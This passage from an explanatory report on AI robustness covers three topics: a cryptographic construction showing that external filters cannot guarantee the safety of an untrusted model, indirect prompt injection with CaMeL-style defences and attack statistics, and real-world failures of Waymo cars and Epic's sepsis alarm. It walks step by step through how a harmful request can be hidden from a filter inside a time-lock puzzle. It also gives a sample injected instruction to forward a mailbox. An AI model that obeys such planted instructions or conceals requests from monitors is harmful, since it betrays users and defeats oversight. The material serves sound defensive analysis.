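the remainder after dividing by $n$. Anyone can compute it by squaring $r$ and taking the remainder $t$ times in a row. Cryptographers believe that there is no substantially faster way without knowing $p$ and $q$, even with many computers working in parallel. The puzzle's creator does know them, and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=3$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the slow way takes ten squarings. The creator divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4=16$, which is the same answer. With large primes and a large $t$, this saves an enormous amount of work.

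An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some extra processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A harmless language model normally uses random bits to choose its next words. The attacker supplies the disguised bits instead, and the result is an ordinary-looking prompt.
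3. The target model works out the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.

A filter without enough time to compute $t$ squarings can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it would have to reject innocent prompts as often as it rejects prompts like this one.

The argument's weak point is its third step, because Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that carries it out. Their theorem shows that weak filters can't protect every possible model, but not that they fail to protect the chatbots people use. Ball and colleagues agree that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

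The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the bits, and that the filter can't see inside the model. A quantum computer could solve this puzzle quickly, but newer puzzles are based on a version of the noisy linear equations problem, which is thought to resist quantum computers. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, Ball and colleagues can make weaker assumptions, and even filters with more computing power than the model fail. This case matters to someone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust.

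Filtering the answers can still work when harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that it can also fail, even when the filter runs longer than the model, but their proof defines harm in terms of a puzzle hidden in the answer. That is a reasonable way to represent a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. It is less relevant to weapon instructions, because a filter can usually check an answer that an attacker can readily understand.

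Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems show that such filters can't guarantee the safety of an untrusted model, but several defences remain possible. A filter without a guarantee can still stop most real attacks. A filter can also use as much computing as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then need the untrusted model. Finally, a filter can use the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the decrypted request has to exist somewhere in the model's computation, although a probe might not find it.

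### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents face a further problem because they read material that neither the user nor the developer wrote, and an attacker can place instructions in it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list emails, documents and code repositories as sources of this attack, called indirect prompt injection. A filter for dangerous topics offers little protection, because "forward this file to the following address" is a normal instruction when it comes from the user.

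Developers have made models much better at ignoring such instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for web-browsing agents in Anthropic's system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. Also in the system card, a broader test by the security company Gray Swan found a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows low failure rates when attacks come directly through the chat, but higher rates when they come through tools and outside content.

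Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3 percent, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. An attacker who finds an attack that works can put it on a page that thousands of agents visit. Vaughan (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have broken twelve published defences with success rates above 90 percent, although those defences had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks.

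### Limiting what an attack can do

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. They accepted that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a language model, and designed CaMeL to limit what the attacker gains when that happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. One plans the work without seeing untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't use any tools.

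Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in recent emails and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox.

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the reading model extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.
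2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reading model goes through the emails and returns an address. Even if it is fooled by the hidden instruction, it has no means of forwarding anything, and the program contains no step that does so.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the emails. Before sending the message, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the action according to the labels.

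The labels are necessary because a fixed plan doesn't protect the data. The attacker's email might give the attacker's own address as Bob's new one. The program would then follow the planned steps but send the message to the wrong person. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources prevents this.

That policy also blocks the message when the address is really Bob's, because a label only records where a value came from. The developer could ask the user to confirm the address or take it from a trusted address book. A more permissive policy could depend on who may read the content. It would let "Meeting at 3pm" go to an unconfirmed address, since that would do little harm, but would block a confidential attachment.

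This protection doesn't depend on the wording or length of the attack, so it needs neither a measure of distance between texts nor a definition of a good answer. It requires correct labels, sensible policies and an interpreter without serious bugs. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some of its features make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

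The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks while keeping task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL took significantly longer than simpler defences, and the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool requests. Vaughan points out that AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set rather than adaptive.

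Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful requests. If a user writes "do whatever Alice asks in her email", the planning model can't choose the steps before the email is read. Agents that operate a computer screen have a similar problem, because the next click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planning model write a program with loops and branches for different situations. The reading model reports what is on the screen, and additional checks stop the program if they detect an attack. But someone who controls a web page can still try to influence which branch the program takes.

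Because the plan is a short program and not a neural network, software can check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. One of their rules is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{message sent}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". The plan for the message to Bob breaks this rule, so the checker would reject it before the agent had fetched a single email. The planning model then gets a description of the path that breaks the rule and can try to write a better plan. Other rules concern the order of steps, for example that an agent may not disconnect a computer from the network until the security team has approved it. To keep the number of states finite, the checker assumes that any loop may stop or continue after each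 round. This can make it reject some safe plans, but it doesn't hide violations.

CaMeL doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trusted. It also doesn't check whether an answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's report and the report contains false sales figures, a faithful summary will repeat them. The report may also contain a hidden instruction to leave out the supplier's debts, and the reading model may follow it. The interpreter will still deliver the summary, because the user is allowed to read it. If the user then asks the agent to pay the supplier a deposit, the request is trusted and the payment breaks no policy.

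## Driverless cars and a hospital sepsis alarm in daily use

Developers can prove little in advance about a driverless taxi or a hospital alarm, because nobody can write down exactly what either should do in every situation. They rely mostly on the system's record, which is useful only if someone notices the failures. If a driverless car enters a closed freeway lane, its cameras film it and the police may see it. It is harder to notice when an alarm misses a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because no alert goes off and the patient may look for hours like any other patient without one.

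### Where the cars may drive

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It has to declare its cars' operational design domain, the conditions they are designed for. For California, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at all speed limits, day and night, in any rain or fog. Without a driver, the cars must stay inside an approved area and off roads with widespread snow or ice.

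Waymo designed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over, when they meet conditions they weren't designed to drive in. The car uses its sensors and a detailed 3D map to pick a place to stop. Stopping is the driving equivalent of abstention, but it carries some risk because a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle.

The car can also request help from Waymo's Remote Assistance staff, who look at its camera images and send information or suggestions, such as a way around an obstruction. Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to calling this autonomous driving because people do so much behind the scenes.

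Both fallbacks usually require the car to detect that something is wrong. Snow on the road is fairly easy to recognise. A freeway lane closed with cones is harder, because it is still part of a freeway, and freeways are on the list.

### Fewer injuries on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

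| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and corrects for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on the first 56.7 million miles. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. For crashes in which an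 airbag inflated, which Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting, the reduction was 82 percent.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on three crashes. A fleet that averages almost nine such crashes over that distance in the long run could have three by chance, so the true reduction may be closer to 85 percent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The results by city are hard to reconcile with Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles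 and 35 percent in San Francisco, whereas in Waymo's analysis San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90 percent.

The two analyses count different crashes, so both may be right. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the comparison, since Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A large benefit on city streets still seems well established.

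### Through the cones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well the cars detected closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

The resulting recall file from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes would help only with the first. In the second case, a car may have recognised the cones and still entered the closed lane to avoid something it rated as more dangerous.

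Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and according to Sataua, freeway rides gradually returned in late July.

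The repair wasn't enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

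On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesman cited the cars' repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes one as concerning closed freeway lanes and the other as concerning manual traffic control, where the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of the month, one of the two problems still had no permanent fix, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways to avoid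 closed lanes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, for another 2026 recall, describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The declared conditions included freeways and rain but gave no limit on how much water could be on the road.

### How a good average can hide a bad scene

The 82 percent figure and the freeway ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, so the figure doesn't cover the roads where these failures happened. It also counts only crashes, so a car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone would not be included.

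Such failures could go unnoticed even in an average that included them, if they were rare. Suppose 10 of every million miles involve closed lanes, and the cars injure someone once in those 10 miles. Waymo's rate would rise from its current 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to 1.67. That would still be 56 percent below the human rate of 3.77, although the cars would be extremely dangerous to road crews.

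Software failures also come in clusters, because cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way, as seven did on 18 May. A human driver's mistake at a closure doesn't make the next driver repeat it. Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but the intervals would be too narrow if one confusing scene could cause many cars to crash at once.

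These failures happened without an attacker, and no number of ordinary miles limits how often someone could cause them by moving cones on purpose.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare with human drivers yet. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of none in $N$ miles is then $e^{-rN}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none is given by

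$$e^{-rN}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate after $N$ miles without a death. US traffic causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. It would need 474 million miles if there were one death and 630 million if there were two.

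Waymo's 271 million miles would be slightly too few even with no deaths. The company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and it advises against using national averages because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

The bound also assumes that all the miles, past and future, come from the same source and that the same system drives them. Strictly, a software update resets $N$ to zero. Driving 300 million miles takes 60 weeks at five million miles a week, but Waymo issued software repairs within weeks in 2026. Reimer raises the same problem about the crash statistics, since the cars now on the road may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles.

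Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too little to compare, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It also says that researchers often pool data from different manufacturers' products when they evaluate a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what the whole programme has achieved, but it can't show that the next update is safe.

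Waymo therefore tests each version before release. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can run the same simulated crashes on every new version, but they can't repeat the same drive on real roads. Simulating crashes that people caused is unlikely to reveal software mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

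The same bound shows why a repair like the one in June is hard to check. If Waymo had driven the new software past 100 closures without a mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent per closure. At that rate, a fleet that passed 1,000 closures a month would enter about 30 of them.

Waymo's record is also weaker evidence about a new city than about the cities where its cars already drive. Its injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five main areas, which is encouraging for another city with similar roads and weather. But none of its current cities gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in a snowy one.

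### An alarm that missed two thirds of the cases

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. The model regularly recalculates each patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis can kill within days, so early treatment matters.

The best-known outside test was published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Andrew Wong and colleagues studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

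At the threshold Wong and colleagues tested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Detectors of unfamiliar images can also produce mostly false alarms. More damagingly, doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases the model caught. The alert was less likely to have changed anything in the other 660.

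Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a revised version, which it recommends training on each hospital's own records. The new version uses a more standard definition of sepsis and relies less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses those orders partly predicts what the staff already know.

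In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on more than 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. When they counted only scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that the original model's accuracy also varied considerably across nine hospitals in one network.

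A weak model can still help if staff use it well. In a randomised trial of about 600 patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, emergency staff who received alerts from Epic's model gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the alerts.

The University of California San Diego built its own sepsis alarm, COMPOSER, which uses conformal prediction to detect patients unlike those in its training data and makes no prediction for them. After two emergency departments began using it, deaths among sepsis patients were 17 percent lower than expected. The study compared outcomes before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

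Local training makes Epic's revised model slightly different in every hospital. A hospital therefore can't learn from any of these studies how well the model works on its own patients, and has to test its own version.

### Why drift goes unseen

Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change while the model stays the same. It is sometimes obvious, as when Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020 and Epic's original model raised 43 percent more alerts a day across 24 hospitals, although they had 35 percent fewer patients. Michigan Medicine switched its alerts off that April. Hospitals can count alerts without knowing which patients have sepsis, so monitoring the alert rate is an easy way to detect this kind of change.

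A fall in sensitivity is much harder to see, because the alarm produces no alert to count when it misses a patient. Staff may diagnose sepsis many hours later, and a reliable label may require an expert to read the patient's whole record. Methods that use feedback to adjust a threshold, like those for prediction sets, need the correct answer much sooner.

Treatment also changes the outcome the model is meant to predict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the alarm flags 60 of them along with 140 others, for a sensitivity of 60 percent. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the flagged patients, the hospital records only 70 cases, of which the alarm flagged 30. Its measured sensitivity falls to 43 percent, and the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms. Retraining the model on these records teaches it to rate similar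 patients as low risk.

The bias can also make the alarm look better than it is, because staff may test flagged patients more thoroughly and find infections that they would overlook in others.

Randomly withholding some alerts would give a fair comparison, but few hospitals would do this once they believe the alarm saves lives. They would more readily accept having experts regularly review a random sample of patients, including some who never triggered an alert. The sample has to be large. If experts find 100 sepsis cases and the alarm caught 60, the true sensitivity could be from about 50 to 70 percent, so a real drop from 60 to 50 percent could be mistaken for chance variation. If 7 percent of stays involve sepsis, finding even 100 cases would mean reviewing more than 1,400 randomly chosen stays.

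### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers must take measures against adversarial inputs and poisoned training data. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. A similar problem arises when a sepsis alarm is retrained on patients whose treatment it influenced.

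The article sets no minimum accuracy, specifies no attack that a system must withstand and puts no limit on drift. It leaves measurement methods to later work by the European Commission and others, and technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps. A developer could meet the accuracy requirement with a fairly low figure, as long as it reported the figure honestly and could defend it as appropriate.

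Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Driverless cars mostly fall outside the article because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.

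In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. A sepsis alarm's status depends partly on whether doctors can check the basis for its advice themselves. Many hospitals were already using Epic's original model without FDA clearance when Wong and colleagues tested it.

A manufacturer normally needs new approval for a significant change to a device, which is awkward for a model that needs regular retraining. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

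| Rule | What a company must show | Is there a measurable standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | appropriate accuracy and robustness | no general number; the developer states its own accuracy |
| FDA change plan | an updated model passes the planned tests | yes, but separately for each product |
| California's freeway ban on Waymo | effective corrective action | no published number |
| California's emergency zones | driverless cars stay out | yes, no car may enter |

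The last row comes from new state rules, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. When officials close an area in an emergency, driverless cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. Anyone can check compliance from the cars' positions. The company receives the boundary directly, so the cars don't have to recognise the closure from cones or hand signals.

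The FDA's approach comes closest to a measurable standard for an AI model, since a plan can require, for example, that a retrained version match the old one's sensitivity on a fixed set of patients. But it covers only changes the manufacturer makes, and a sepsis alarm can also become less accurate because the patients change, even if the model stays the same. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect drift.
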